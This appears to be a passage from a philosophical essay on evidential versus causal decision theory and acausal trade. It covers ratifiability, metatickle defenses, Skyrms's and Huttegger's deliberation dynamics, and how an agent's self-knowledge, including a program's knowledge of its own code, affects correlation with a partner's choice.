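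Skyrms also proves that an agent must expect to do something ratifiable if she meets certain conditions. She will receive some information, perhaps just by sitting and thinking, and will then maximize expected utility by CDT's formula. She must also know this in advance, and know which act she would choose after each thing she might learn. Such an agent is certain from the start that she will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and, for the same reason, that she will refuse the 1-for-3 deal. The probability that her partner pays given that she pays is then undefined, and so is d.

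Assuming that the agent is certain she will take a ratifiable option quickly removes the conflict between EDT and CDT, but such an agent already knows that she will choose as CDT recommends. An evidentialist doesn't know this about herself. Skyrms warns against underestimating the assumption, which can even be impossible to satisfy. Suppose a demon has perfectly predicted which of two options an agent will take. It charges her 50 for the first if it predicted the first, and 100 for the second if it predicted the second. She would pay nothing if she could take the option it had not predicted, so neither option is ratifiable, and she cannot be certain of taking one that is.

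### Why dominance matters

Even if self-knowledge always made acts independent of states, it would not always make EDT agree with CDT. Sobel's case of the man in the cinema, who takes going for popcorn as a sign that there is some, already showed this for Eells's defense. The same case counts against Jeffrey's requirement. If the man had finally decided to go, he would be nearly sure there was popcorn, so going would look best. If he had finally decided to stay but then found himself going, he would suspect that the hidden signal was at work, and going would still look best. Only going is therefore ratifiable, although he starts out nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out.

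Sobel (1991), in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, maintains that even ideal followers of CDT and EDT would act differently in some problems without a dominant act. Sobel blames tickle defenses on the early focus on Newcomb's problem, where the act CDT recommends also happens to be dominant, and suspects that nobody would have tried them if people had noticed sooner that dominance was incidental.

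Acausal deals normally have a dominant option. Refusing dominates in the 1-for-3 deal, and serving one's own values dominates in the large-world deals of Treutlein's model. Once an agent's compliance gives her no evidence about her partners, EDT gives her no reason to comply.

A joint project can be an exception. Suppose two agents who cannot communicate can each spend 1 unit on half of a project that is worth 3 units to each if completed and nothing otherwise. Contributing is better if the partner contributes and worse if he does not, so neither option dominates. Suppose also that the two share a disposition of the kind described earlier, which makes each contribute with probability 0.9 if it is cooperative and 0.1 if it is not. The agent deciding whether to contribute is only 20 percent confident that the disposition is cooperative.

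Her probability that her partner contributes is 0.26, so contributing is worth −0.22 under CDT, which recommends against it. Her probability that her partner contributes, given that she does, is 0.65, so contributing is worth 0.96 under EDT. If she decides to contribute, and treats the decision as the same evidence that the act would have been, her probability that her partner contributes rises to 0.65. Carrying out the decision then gives her no further evidence, but contributing is still worth 0.96. Screening off therefore doesn't reverse her choice, and CDT, applied to her new probabilities, also recommends contributing.

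### Correlated slips

Jeffrey's solution to the prisoner's dilemma assumes that once a prisoner has decided, his performance tells him nothing more about the other prisoner. Van Fraassen's case of correlated slips, which Armendt later used against Eells, was originally a problem for this assumption. If whatever stops one prisoner from confessing tends to stop the other too, a prisoner who has decided to confess but finds himself silent should expect the other to be silent as well. Whichever choice he has made, he should expect about one year in prison if he stays silent and about four if he confesses. Silence is therefore the only ratifiable choice in this case, although Jeffrey remained sure that the prisoner should confess.

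If the two parties' slips are perfectly correlated in the same way, paying becomes the only ratifiable choice in the 1-for-3 deal, because paying would be worth 2 and not paying would be worth 0 whatever the parties have decided. As before, this gives neither party a reason to decide to pay, since the good news comes only from the slip.

The case also shows that Eells needs an assumption about slips. His premises make the partner's act independent of the agent's *choice*, but her payoff depends on what she actually does. Armendt gives a condition under which her act is as independent of the partner's as her choice is. Both when the partner pays and when he does not, she must be as likely to choose refusal and accidentally pay as to choose payment and accidentally refuse, so that the two kinds of accident cancel out. In van Fraassen's case, accidental payments are more common when the partner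 pays, so the two kinds do not cancel out. Armendt finds no principle of rationality that would require an agent to believe her slips are symmetrical.

Skyrms's definition avoids the problem. Suppose a prisoner stays silent, for whatever reason. The other prisoner is then almost certainly silent too, and if we hold that fixed, the first would have done better to confess. Silence is therefore not ratifiable, whether or not slips are correlated. But holding the other prisoner's act fixed requires judging that one's own act does not influence it, and Jeffrey had hoped to do without such causal judgments.

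### Jeffrey's retreat

By the time the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* appeared in 1983, Jeffrey no longer thought ratifiability solved every problem of this kind. He wrote that it gave the right answers in many of the troublesome cases but "alas!" not in all. Sobel guesses that Jeffrey added this aside just before the book went to press.

Jeffrey later questioned whether Newcomb problems are decision problems at all. In *Decision*, he objects that they come with too much information. Let p₁ and p₀ be the probabilities that the partner complies given that the agent does and given that she does not, and let q₁ be the probability that she complies given that he does. Together these fix the odds that she complies:

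P(comply) / P(refuse) = q₁p₀ / ((1 − q₁)p₁)

In the shared-disposition version of the 1-for-3 deal, p₁ and q₁ are both 0.82 and p₀ is 0.18, so the odds that the agent complies are exactly even. An agent who treats all three figures as given has therefore settled how likely she is to comply before she deliberates.

Jeffrey thinks that in a genuine decision, p₁ and p₀ stay constant while the agent's probability of complying moves towards 0 or 1. He calls this constancy *rigidity* and proposes it as the criterion for whether an agent treats one thing as promoting another. The shared disposition fails this test because p₀ rises from 0.18 to 0.50 as the agent's confidence that it is cooperative rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

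Jeffrey's own example is a smoker who accepts the statistician R. A. Fisher's hypothesis that a gene inclines people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Carriers continue smoking with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.5, whatever the smoker believes about his own genes. According to Jeffrey, the smoker is less making up his mind than trying to discover how it is already made up. Quitting would be good news because it would be evidence that he lacks the gene, but it is not really an option for him.

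Jeffrey kept to this more radical view. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, reports that Jeffrey compared Newcomb problems to Escher's staircase in 2004. Fitelson (2005), in a review that shares the title of Jeffrey's last book, *Subjective Probability*, describes Jeffrey as renouncing much of what he had been saying about Newcomb's problem for years.

Jeffrey's complaint does not apply to exact copies who decide deterministically. For them, p₁ is 1 and p₀ is 0 however confident the agent is that she will comply, so both figures are rigid. Since q₁ is also 1, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and she can assign any odds. By Jeffrey's test, she treats her own choice as promoting her copy's. A defender of CDT will take this as a reason to reject the test, and can point out that by the same test the copy's choice also promotes hers. Near copies who slip one time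 in ten fail the test because their probabilities shift as they do for agents with a shared disposition.

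## What happens to the correlation as an agent deliberates

Eells and Jeffrey both relied on what an agent knows about herself by the end of deliberation, but they originally said little about how she learns it. Huttegger considers this the most glaring gap in the metatickle defense. Skyrms proposed a model of the process in 1982 and found that an agent who keeps applying EDT while she learns about herself may never come to agree with CDT.

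### Deliberation as a feedback loop

An agent who has not made up her mind can still assign each of her options a probability that she will end up choosing it. (Spohn objects to giving one's own acts probabilities at all, but every model in this section does so.) In an acausal deal, if she finds herself leaning towards compliance, she has some reason to think that her partner is leaning the same way. This may change the expected utilities of complying and refusing, and therefore how she leans. She repeats this process until her probabilities stop changing.

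For a choice between two acts, Skyrms assumes that the probability of an act rises while it has the higher expected utility, falls while it has the lower, and stays the same when they tie. An agent who expects to maximize expected utility, and who treats her current expected utilities as the best estimate of her final ones, should become more confident of choosing the act whose expected utility is currently higher. Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, gives Skyrms's more general condition for problems with many acts. A rule for revising the probabilities "seeks the good" if it raises the probability only of acts that are better than the agent's current mixture of inclinations, and raises the combined probability of all such acts.

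This law of motion does not by itself bring EDT closer to CDT. If the probability of the million given each act stays fixed, one-boxing keeps the higher expected utility and the agent becomes certain that she will one-box. Skyrms therefore represents the metatickle by adding the assumption that the difference between the two conditional probabilities shrinks continuously to zero as the agent approaches certainty that she will one-box or certainty that she will two-box.

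In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right nine times in ten, a prediction of one-boxing is initially 0.8 more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected utility as long as this difference is above 0.001, so an undecided agent moves towards one-boxing. The difference shrinks as she becomes more confident that she will one-box, and the two acts tie when it reaches 0.001. Any more confidence would make two-boxing look better and draw her back, so she stays just short of certainty, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts", as Skyrms puts it. For example, if the difference is 3.2 times the product of her probabilities for the two acts, she ends up 99.97 percent confident that she will one-box.

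If an agent starts out nearly certain that she will two-box, the difference is already too small to make one-boxing attractive, so she becomes certain of two-boxing. An agent's initial inclination therefore determines which of two stable outcomes she reaches.

### Hesitant compliance in the 1-for-3 deal

Skyrms's argument was about Newcomb's problem, but it assumes only the law of motion, continuous change, and a correlation that is initially strong enough for EDT to favour the dominated act. It therefore also applies to the 1-for-3 deal if the agent's d behaves in the same way. We don't know whether it does, because nobody has measured how d changes as people deliberate about such deals.

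Let p be the agent's probability that she will comply, and suppose that

d = 2.56p(1 − p)

This function, which is only an illustration, makes d equal to 0.64 when she is evenly undecided, as in the earlier examples, and zero when she is certain either way. The acts tie when d is 1/3, which happens when p is about 0.154 or 0.846. Between these points complying looks better, so p rises. Outside them refusing looks better, so p falls back to 0.846 if it starts above that point and to zero if it starts below 0.154. So 0.846 is a stable resting point and 0.154 is an unstable one, and about 85 percent of the possible starting points lead to hesitant compliance.

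The Darwin dynamic, a rule Skyrms borrowed from evolutionary game theory, models deliberation step by step. At each revision, the agent multiplies the probability of an act by its expected utility and divides by the average expected utility of her current mixture of acts. The rule needs positive utilities, so the calculation below first adds 1 to every payoff. It also assumes that she thinks her partner is, overall, as likely to comply as she is.

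| Revisions so far | Probability that she complies | d | Value of complying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.55 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 1.58 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 1.61 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.65 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 1.68 | 1.64 |
| Limit | 0.85 | 0.33 | 1.69 | 1.69 |

As the agent grows confident that she and her partner are both cooperative, complying becomes slightly more attractive to her. Refusing becomes more attractive much faster, because she increasingly expects her partner to comply even if she doesn't.

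It is not obvious what an agent should do in such a state. Harper interprets the final probabilities as the best estimate of what the agent would do if forced to choose. Huttegger says that both acts are arguably permissible, which is enough to conflict with CDT, because CDT forbids one of them. This is a partial success for a defender of acausal trade, because EDT still allows the agent to comply, though it no longer requires her to. Two parties in this state can each expect 1.69, compared with nothing if both are certain to refuse.

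The outcome depends on the terms of the deal. If each party could give the other 100 units by giving up 1, the stable point would be at 99.6 percent. If each could give only 1.5 units, d would have to exceed 2/3 for giving to be worthwhile. It never does in this example, so deliberation would end in refusal from any undecided starting point.

### Eells and the urgency to act

Eells replied in 1984 with a model in which the agent repeatedly calculates expected utilities, leans towards an act, and recalculates in light of that leaning. He kept the assumption that the correlation disappears as the agent nears certainty, but dropped Skyrms's law of motion. His agent may also feel some urgency to decide, which makes her avoid indecision late in deliberation. Eells argued that she would then take both boxes.

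Huttegger objects that an agent's tendency to hurry or procrastinate is not part of her probabilities, her utilities or the rule for combining them. An argument that depends on it defends a new theory of deliberation instead of showing that EDT agrees with CDT. Huttegger also doubts that urgency by itself favours two-boxing over one-boxing. The same doubt applies to the deal. At 0.846 the two acts have equal expected utility, so a wish to get the decision over with gives the agent no reason to refuse. If she chose the act she was already leaning towards, she would comply.

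### Huttegger's independence dynamics

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's law of motion but rejects his other assumption because it equates the end of deliberation with certainty about what one will do. An agent may have learned everything introspection can teach her about the state of the world and still be undecided.

Jeffrey's smoker in *Decision* illustrates the difference. He initially puts his chance of cancer at 9.3 percent if he continues smoking and 2.5 percent if he quits. If he became certain that he had the bad version of the gene, both figures would be 20 percent. If he became certain that he had the good version, both would be 1 percent. In either case, smoking would no longer be evidence about cancer, and he would prefer to continue. But his probability of continuing would only have moved from 62 percent to 90 percent with the bad version, or to 50 percent with the good one.

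The shared disposition in the 1-for-3 deal works the same way. The switching point found earlier corresponds to about a 0.84 probability of complying, almost exactly the stable point in the illustration above. But if the agent could learn which disposition she has by reflecting further, she would have no reason to stop there just because the acts tied.

In Huttegger's model, the two conditional probabilities change regardless of the agent's current inclination. The lower one rises and the higher one falls until they are equal, and then they stay equal. Huttegger calls this the *independence dynamics*. The agent may be drawn towards one-boxing at first, while the correlation is strong. But the probabilities keep converging even when the two acts have equal expected utility, so two-boxing eventually has the higher expected utility, and the agent becomes certain that she will take both boxes.

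Suppose that in the 1-for-3 deal p₁ and p₀ start at 0.82 and 0.18, and that each revision removes a tenth of the difference between them, d. An agent starts evenly undecided and revises her inclinations by the Darwin dynamic. After seven revisions she is 82 percent confident of complying, but d has fallen to 0.31, which is too low to make complying worthwhile, and her confidence starts to decline. It is below one half after sixteen revisions and below 3 percent after twenty-five.

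In this calculation, she ends up thinking her partner is 50 percent likely to comply whatever she does, which is odd if he reasons as she does. Huttegger notes the same oddity in the simplest version of the model for Newcomb's problem, where it comes from requiring the two probabilities to add up to one. In another version, an agent who becomes certain of two-boxing also becomes certain that the opaque box is empty. The corresponding agent in the deal would be certain that both parties will refuse.

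Huttegger also argues that the resting point in Skyrms's model is fragile. If anything slightly weakens the correlation while the acts are tied, two-boxing becomes better and deliberation starts moving again. This is persuasive if the agent has more to discover about herself. However, Huttegger assumes that the correlation keeps weakening and does not derive this from anything more basic. Once d is below the threshold and stays there, an EDT agent unsurprisingly chooses the dominant act. The important question for acausal trade is whether thinking longer would bring d that low.

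### Correlations that deliberation cannot remove

Deliberation cannot weaken a perfect correlation without making the agent incoherent. Skyrms proved a general result of this kind in 1990, using a problem in which a "nice demon" has predicted which of two acts the agent will choose. If the prediction is correct, she receives 1 for the first act or 2 for the second. She is certain that the prediction is correct.

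Suppose deliberation later made her less than certain that the demon is right. While she was still certain, she would consider a bet that pays a dollar if the demon is wrong to be worth nothing, so a bettor could get it from her for free. Once she began to doubt the demon, the bettor could sell the bet back to her at a positive price and make a guaranteed profit. To avoid this, she must remain certain.

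The acts therefore keep their evidential values of 1 and 2 throughout. But if she settles on either act, the causal value of the other is zero. Skyrms concludes that any coherent model in which the conditional probabilities change continuously has at least one coherent starting point from which EDT and CDT still disagree about the value of some act at the end of deliberation.

The argument about betting applies directly to an agent whose partner is an exact copy, although Skyrms did not apply the theorem to acausal trade. The agent gives zero probability to the outcomes in which only one of them complies, and must keep doing so. Complying is then worth 2 and refusing 0 however long she deliberates, and she becomes certain that she will comply. The same can happen in Huttegger's model, where an agent with a perfect correlation moves towards one-boxing and, under many rules of revision, never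 loses the correlation.

Skyrms mentions a possible reply, that a rational agent should not start out by giving a mismatch zero probability. This reply is hard to maintain for two runs of the same deterministic program. But the correlation is protected only while that probability is exactly zero, so the protection does not extend to near copies.

### Whether a partner supplies hidden factors

Huttegger allows that deliberation may fail to remove an imperfect correlation. It may repeat itself without producing new information, and it may miss the hidden factors described earlier that keep an agent from seeing herself as acting with integrity. His claim is therefore weaker than Frank Ramsey's thesis that an agent's present choice never gives her evidence about the past.

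An EDT agent can reach the causal verdict even if the correlation does not disappear completely, but how far it has to fall differs greatly between problems. Suppose hidden factors keep d from falling below 0.05. In Newcomb's problem that is fifty times the threshold, so the agent would still one-box. In the 1-for-3 deal it is far below the threshold, so she would refuse. But if a thousand partners could each give her 3 units, as in an earlier example, a d of 0.05 would be more than enough for her to comply.

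A partner who merely resembles the agent has never examined her, so he does not know more about her than she does, as a predictor might. But a hidden factor can affect both parties' choices without anyone knowing about it. They might share a temperament that neither can detect, or be liable to the correlated slips that Armendt discusses. If the parties otherwise choose independently, d equals the probability that such a factor determines both choices, as with the shared train of thought considered earlier. To keep the 1-for-3 deal for this reason, the agent would have to think it more than 1/3 likely that something other than her reasons will determine her choice. In a deal with much larger benefits, a small doubt about her own control could be enough, and most people probably ought to have some such doubt.

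In some acausal trades, the partner predicts the agent by simulating her. He is more like Newcomb's predictor, and may notice things about her that she cannot. But if he only reproduces her deliberation, and it ends in refusal, his simulation will too. His prediction helps her only if it uses something her own reflection leaves out.

The parties may also go through the same deliberation without a hidden factor keeping them together. Skyrms studied such a process in games and called it *updating by emulation*. Each player knows the other's initial inclinations and rule of revision, repeats the other's calculations at every stage, and uses the result to estimate what the other will do. Skyrms proved that, under these assumptions, deliberation is at rest only when the players are in a Nash equilibrium.

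The only Nash equilibrium of the 1-for-3 deal is for both parties to refuse. If both start with a 0.5 probability of complying and revise it using the Darwin dynamic, that probability falls to 0.38, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.03 over four revisions. Their probabilities match at every stage, but cooperation still fails because each party, as CDT requires, treats the other's current probability as fixed when comparing her own two acts. An exact match gives an agent a reason to comply only if she treats her own next move as evidence about her partner's. Her ability to do this depends on whether she already knows where their shared deliberation is heading.

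### Deals without a dominant act

Huttegger's result is robust in Newcomb's problem because it doesn't depend on how the conditional probabilities converge. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, explains why by working out when the two acts tie. Suppose the dominated act yields a in the good state and b in the bad one, and the dominant act yields c more in each. They tie when the conditional probabilities of the good state given each act differ by c/(a − b). The dominant act is better when the difference is smaller than that, so it must eventually become better under any process that brings the difference to zero.

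Khan proves this for every problem with payoffs of this form, including the 1-for-3 deal, where a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and the threshold is 1/3. So if the correlation disappears, the proof shows that refusal follows in the deal, and we don't have to rely on an analogy with Newcomb's problem. In both problems, it is still an assumption that the correlation disappears.

Matters are different when neither act dominates. In Khan's example, a traveller named Tereza meets Death in Damascus and learns that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people well, will be waiting in one of the cities. Surviving is worth 10, dying is worth 0, and fleeing subtracts 1. As soon as she leans towards one city, she has evidence that Death will be there, and the other begins to look better under CDT.

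Tereza's two options tie when the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays and the probability that he is there given that she flees add up to 0.9. Khan considers the case where the two probabilities move toward each other in equal steps, which seems a natural choice because neither is more trustworthy. Their sum then stays the same, so deliberation cannot move it from one side of 0.9 to the other. If the probabilities start at 0.01 and 0.99, the sum is 1 and Tereza becomes certain that she will stay. If they start at 0.05 and 0.80, the sum is 0.85 and she becomes certain that she will flee.

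If Death is right 99 times in 100, James Joyce's sophisticated version of CDT instead has her flee with probability 0.474. An EDT agent can reach the same figure in Huttegger's model. But except in a special case where her inclination never changes, the probabilities must converge by some other route and at exactly the right speed. Khan considers this forced, and concludes that the metatickle approach has not reconciled the two theories in general. Similarly, Armendt noted in 1988 that where an agent ends up in an unstable problem depends on her initial beliefs and on how she learns from watching herself deliberate.

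Most acausal deals have a dominant option, but the joint project described earlier, which is worthless unless both parties contribute, does not. Contributing is worthwhile if the probability that the partner contributes, given that the agent does, is above 1/3. In the earlier example, that probability was 0.65, and it was 0.12 given that she does not contribute. If the two probabilities converge by equal steps, they meet at about 0.39, and she contributes. If they instead converge on her initial overall estimate of 0.26, she does not. Khan did not analyse a problem with these payoffs, but the difficulty is the same as Tereza's. Even if deliberation removes the correlation entirely, the agent's decision depends on what she comes to believe about her partner while deliberating.

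## Knowing one's own decision procedure

A person can have a program's complete code without knowing what the program will output. Similarly, an agent may know every step of her decision procedure without knowing what she will decide. Or she may know what she will decide, except for some random noise. These two kinds of self-knowledge affect an acausal deal very differently.

### Description and output

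Suppose the agent in the 1-for-3 deal is a deterministic program that has read its own code. It knows that its partner runs the same code on the same input, but it has not yet worked out what the code does in this case. From the code, it can infer that the two outputs match, so d is 1, as with any exact copy, and EDT recommends complying. Self-knowledge supports the correlation here, because the agent would be less sure of a match if it had not read the code.

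*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) represents the connection between an agent's decision and its twin's by adding decision rules to the usual causal diagram. The agent's decision is evidence about its own rule, which is evidence about its twin's rule and so about the twin's decision. An agent that already knew what its rule prescribes in this problem would learn nothing about its twin in this way.

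Knowing the code differs from knowing the output only for agents with limited time to compute. Under standard probability theory, everything that follows logically from what one is certain of has probability 1, so an ideal reasoner who knew its code and input would also know its output. If the output is "comply", refusing has probability zero, and its expected utility is undefined because conditioning on refusal means dividing by zero.

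Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, regard this as a basic obstacle to using EDT as an account of ideal decision-making. They find it unsatisfactory to make the agent artificially uncertain about its act, and they argue that real randomness doesn't help much. In their example, an agent will almost certainly take a bad option and will take the best one only if cosmic rays disturb its circuits. If it supposes that it takes the best option, it infers that it has been damaged and would pay a lot to be reset, so the best option may look worse than the bad one.

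The same thing can happen in a deal between copies. Suppose both are set to refuse, and each would comply only if radiation struck it. An agent that conditions on complying concludes that it is faulty and that its partner is probably intact and so refuses. Complying then looks like a loss of 1. This figure is correct for a copy struck by radiation, but it doesn't measure how the two would have fared if their shared code had made them comply.

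### A policy known up to noise

Designers can make an agent occasionally act at random, which keeps both conditional expected utilities defined. Suppose each copy uses private random bits to do the opposite of what its code recommends 1% of the time. If the agent thinks the code is equally likely to recommend complying or refusing, d is 0.96. Complying is worth 1.94 and refusing 0.06, so EDT recommends complying.

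Suppose the agent knows that the code recommends complying. Only random bits could then make it refuse, and these are not evidence about its partner's bits, so it expects its partner to comply with probability 0.99 whatever it does itself. The expected value of complying is 1.97 and of refusing 2.97, so an EDT agent that is sure it will comply, apart from a rare slip, has reason to refuse. If it knows instead that the code recommends refusing, complying is worth −0.97 and refusing 0.03, so it has reason to refuse, as the code recommends.

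An EDT agent that knows its policy up to private noise therefore can't have a policy of cooperating with its copy. If it believes it will comply, it has a reason to refuse instead, whereas believing it will refuse gives it a reason to do so. The same pattern appears in the table for Jeffrey's ratifiability test, but here it applies even to copies running identical code. Two agents with a policy of refusing average 0.02 each, while two with a policy of complying average 1.98.

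The result depends on the noise being private. If both copies use the same random bits, they slip together, and d is 1 even if both know the policy. If the agent is unsure whether they use the same bits, d equals the probability that they do. For the same reason, an agent that knows its policy in Newcomb's problem still sees its choice as evidence if the predictor can foresee its random bits. However, shared noise is a dubious basis for trade because, as with van Fraassen's correlated slips, the good news would come from the accident that made both parties comply.

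### The chicken rule

One proposed remedy is to prevent the agent from predicting its own act. Under the *chicken rule*, the agent first searches for a proof of what it will do. If it proves that it will comply, it refuses, and vice versa. If it finds no proof, it chooses the act with the highest conditional expected utility.

If the agent's methods of proof are sound, the search always fails. A proof that the agent will comply would cause it to refuse, making the proof's conclusion false. The agent therefore can't rule out either act, and both expected utilities are defined as long as it gives some probability to whatever it can't disprove. It can still prove that a copy will do whatever the agent does, so d is 1 and the agent complies.

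An outsider can run the code and see that the agent will comply, but the agent can't prove this itself, because it would first have to prove that the chicken rule will not be triggered. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the stronger claim that even an observer with full information can't always predict a free agent who does not choose at random. The chicken rule requires only that the agent itself remain unable to prove what it will do.

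The rule protects deals with exact copies much better than deals with similar partners, because it prevents an agent from proving what it will do but still lets it be confident. An agent that has seen its code select compliance in a thousand similar cases may be nearly sure that it will do so again. As before, such confidence leaves d at 1 for an exact copy but lowers it towards zero for a near copy whose errors are independent. Another drawback of the rule is that it can prevent an agent from using self-knowledge to resist some kinds of extortion.

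### Whether deliberation excludes self-prediction

Some philosophers think people are already in the position that the chicken rule is meant to create. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn have argued that an agent can't assign probabilities to the options she is choosing among, a view often summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes this thesis from a weaker one, that an agent can't assign any of her options a probability of 0 or 1.

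*Prediction and Decision* (2026) explains why predicting and deciding seem so different. Both give a person a view about her own future, but the view she reaches by deciding rests on her reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what is likely. It is therefore odd for her to answer "Will I comply?" by studying her past behaviour when she could answer it by deciding.

Spohn considers a person betting on her own choice. If her probabilities are the odds at which she would bet, her willingness to bet should depend on the odds. Suppose white wine is worth 2 to her and red wine 1. If a bet that she will choose red costs 18 and returns 20, she should take it and choose red, which is now worth 3. But she should decline a bet that costs 0.5 and returns 1, because red would then be worth only 1.5. She accepts the worse odds and declines the better ones because she cares about the size of the gain.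 No single betting rate fits both decisions, so Spohn concludes that she has no probability of choosing red.

Rabinowicz points out that one might reject such a close connection between probabilities and betting. That seems right here, because offering an agent a bet on its own choice changes that choice. The bet would then be a misleading measure of the agent's probability for the choice, but the agent could still have had such a probability before the offer.

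In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek adds several objections to the strong thesis. On that thesis, someone could have a probability for her dinner order in the afternoon, lose it when the waiter arrives and regain it once she has chosen, though no evidence explains the loss. But even while deliberating, she can judge that she is more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol. And if she has studied an agent's situation in detail and then discovers that she is that agent, it would be strange if she had to abandon her estimates of what the agent will do.

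In another of Hájek's examples, which directly concerns acausal deals, I believe that my twin will choose as I do. If I can't have a probability for my own choice, I can't have one for his either, because the two would have to be equal. Hájek notes that the problem also arises when the correlation is weaker. In the shared-disposition example, the probability that the partner complies is an average of 0.82 and 0.18, weighted by the agent's own probabilities of complying and refusing. If she has no such probabilities, she can say only that the partner's probability of complying is between 0.18 and 0.82.

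This need not prevent EDT from recommending compliance. Rabinowicz observes that EDT uses the probabilities of consequences given acts, not the probabilities of the acts themselves. An agent could have those conditional probabilities without assigning probabilities to her acts if we drop the usual definition of conditional probability as a ratio of unconditional probabilities. But she would have to leave other probabilities undefined too because, as in Jeffrey's objection to Newcomb problems, the probabilities of consequences given acts and of acts given consequences would together fix how likely she is to comply.

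CDT may have more difficulty. Refusing the 1-for-3 deal is still right under CDT, because refusing dominates. But in the joint project described earlier, contributing is worthwhile under CDT only if the partner is more than 1/3 likely to contribute. If an agent knew only that this probability was between 0.12 and 0.65, CDT would not settle whether she should contribute, while under EDT she still should.

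The strong thesis would remove one threat to acausal trade, since an agent who can't predict her own act can't lose the correlation with her partner's act by predicting hers. But she can also lose it by learning which disposition they share. Even if deliberating stopped her from using that information to predict her own act, she could still use it to predict his. To prevent this, the thesis would have to rule out much more than self-prediction.

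Levi continued to defend the thesis and its importance in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, a reply to Rabinowicz. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) think many of the disagreements are about terminology. They argue that the thesis holds on a model that defines credences by how people would act on them, but fails on a trivial extension of that model. If they are right, whether the agent has a "credence" about her own act matters less to a deal than what she can infer about her partner.

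### Ramsey's thesis and distant partners

The philosopher Frank Ramsey described an agent's present action as "an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, takes this to mean that a free agent treats her acts as independent of everything except their effects. Her choice is therefore not evidence about the past for her, although it may be for an observer. She can smoke without treating it as evidence that she has a harmful gene. The tickle defense was meant to reach the same result, but Price's argument doesn't require her to notice a tickle.

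Price supports this with a version of the *bilking argument*, which Michael Dummett had used in discussing whether people could affect the past. Suppose a woman thinks her choice will match a note in a sealed envelope. If she could open the envelope before choosing, she could read the note and do the opposite. Price concludes that a deliberating agent can't regard her act as correlated with anything she might in principle find out before deciding.

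This argument seems too strong, because being able to learn something is not the same as having learned it. The player at the post office can ignore the correlation once the clerk has told her what the others will do, but her answer may still have been evidence about them before he spoke.

Even if the argument is sound, it does not apply to a partner whom the agent could never contact. She cannot learn his choice before making her own, so she can't set out to break the correlation. The argument depends on what she could know, not on when he chooses, so it makes no difference that he is not in her past. Price recognises that correlations with unknowable states could survive deliberation and says that they would then count as causal by his standards. On that view, CDT properly understood would also recommend complying if the correlation were strong enough.

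But Price has another test, which most acausal deals fail. He imagines assigning people at random to smoke or not. The non-smokers would have the gene as often as the smokers, so the original correlation was no reason to abstain. If a seer could foresee even random assignments in Newcomb's problem, people assigned to one-box would still end up rich, and Price would recommend one-boxing. If a coin toss determines whether an agent complies with an acausal deal, while her partner decides in the ordinary way, the result is no evidence about his reasoning, so d is zero.

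Price expects the two tests to agree because he regards choosing by a random device as a special case of deliberation. That is doubtful when two people's choices are correlated because they reason alike. Tossing a coin replaces the reasoning that correlates their choices, as private random bits did for the two copies. A defender of acausal trade should therefore reject the random test, but then needs another explanation of why EDT permits smoking.

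In *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, Fernandes objects that Price doesn't explain why an agent seems able to override any evidence about her act. Fernandes also tries to explain why a properly made decision is usually no evidence of the past. Tamsin normally takes her umbrella when it rains, so her taking it is usually a sign of rain, but only because she has normally seen the weather. If she decides without any evidence about the weather, her decision is no longer a sign of rain, even to her housemate.

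Fernandes thinks this generally holds for realistic correlations between decisions and the past, and for correlations due to a common cause. These correlations pass through states such as beliefs and desires, which give the agent the relevant evidence before she decides. Like the tickle defense, this argument is more convincing for a partner who shares the agent's temperament than for one who shares her way of reasoning. Fernandes makes an exception for Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, where the correlation need not pass through any such state, but considers the case unrealistic.

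Ramsey's thesis also leads to trouble if the agent is certain that the past determines her act. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, discusses a bet devised by Ahmed. An agent can raise her arm or not, and the payoffs depend on whether yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature guarantee that she won't raise it:

| | Past and laws guarantee that she won't raise it | They do not |
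|---|---|---|
| **Raise arm** | $10 | −$1 |
| **Don't raise arm** | $1 | −$10 |

Raising her arm pays $9 more in each column, so it looks better if she treats her act as independent of the past. But she is certain of determinism, so she knows that she will lose $1 if she raises it and win $1 if she doesn't. Kment and Ahmed both think she should leave her arm down.

Kment's solution combines EDT and CDT. The agent should evaluate her options by EDT on the assumption that facts unaffected by her decision determine her act, and by CDT on the assumption that they don't, then weight the two results by her probability for each assumption. These facts aren't limited to the past, so they can include a distant partner's choice. If w is her probability that such facts determine her act, and d is the same on either assumption, she should comply if wdb exceeds c. The same condition applies to an agent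 who is unsure whether EDT or CDT is right, except that her confidence in EDT takes the place of w.

### Evidence that preserves the correlation

Some self-knowledge eliminates d, so an agent has reason to ask which information is safe to learn. Finnveden answers this question under a "no prediction" assumption, which excludes observations correlated with the act in question.

Let C be the proposition that the partner complies and A the proposition that the agent does. The agent may learn one of several pieces of evidence e, and d(e) is the value that d would have if she learned it. By the law of total probability,

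P(C | A) = Σ P(e | A) × P(C | A & e)

and the same holds with "not A" in place of A. If her act is no evidence about what she will learn, then P(e | A) and P(e | not A) both equal P(e). Subtracting one equation from the other gives

d = Σ P(e) × [P(C | A & e) − P(C | not A & e)] = Σ P(e) × d(e)

The right-hand side is the expected value of d after learning e. Evidence independent of her act can therefore raise or lower d, but the expected change is zero.

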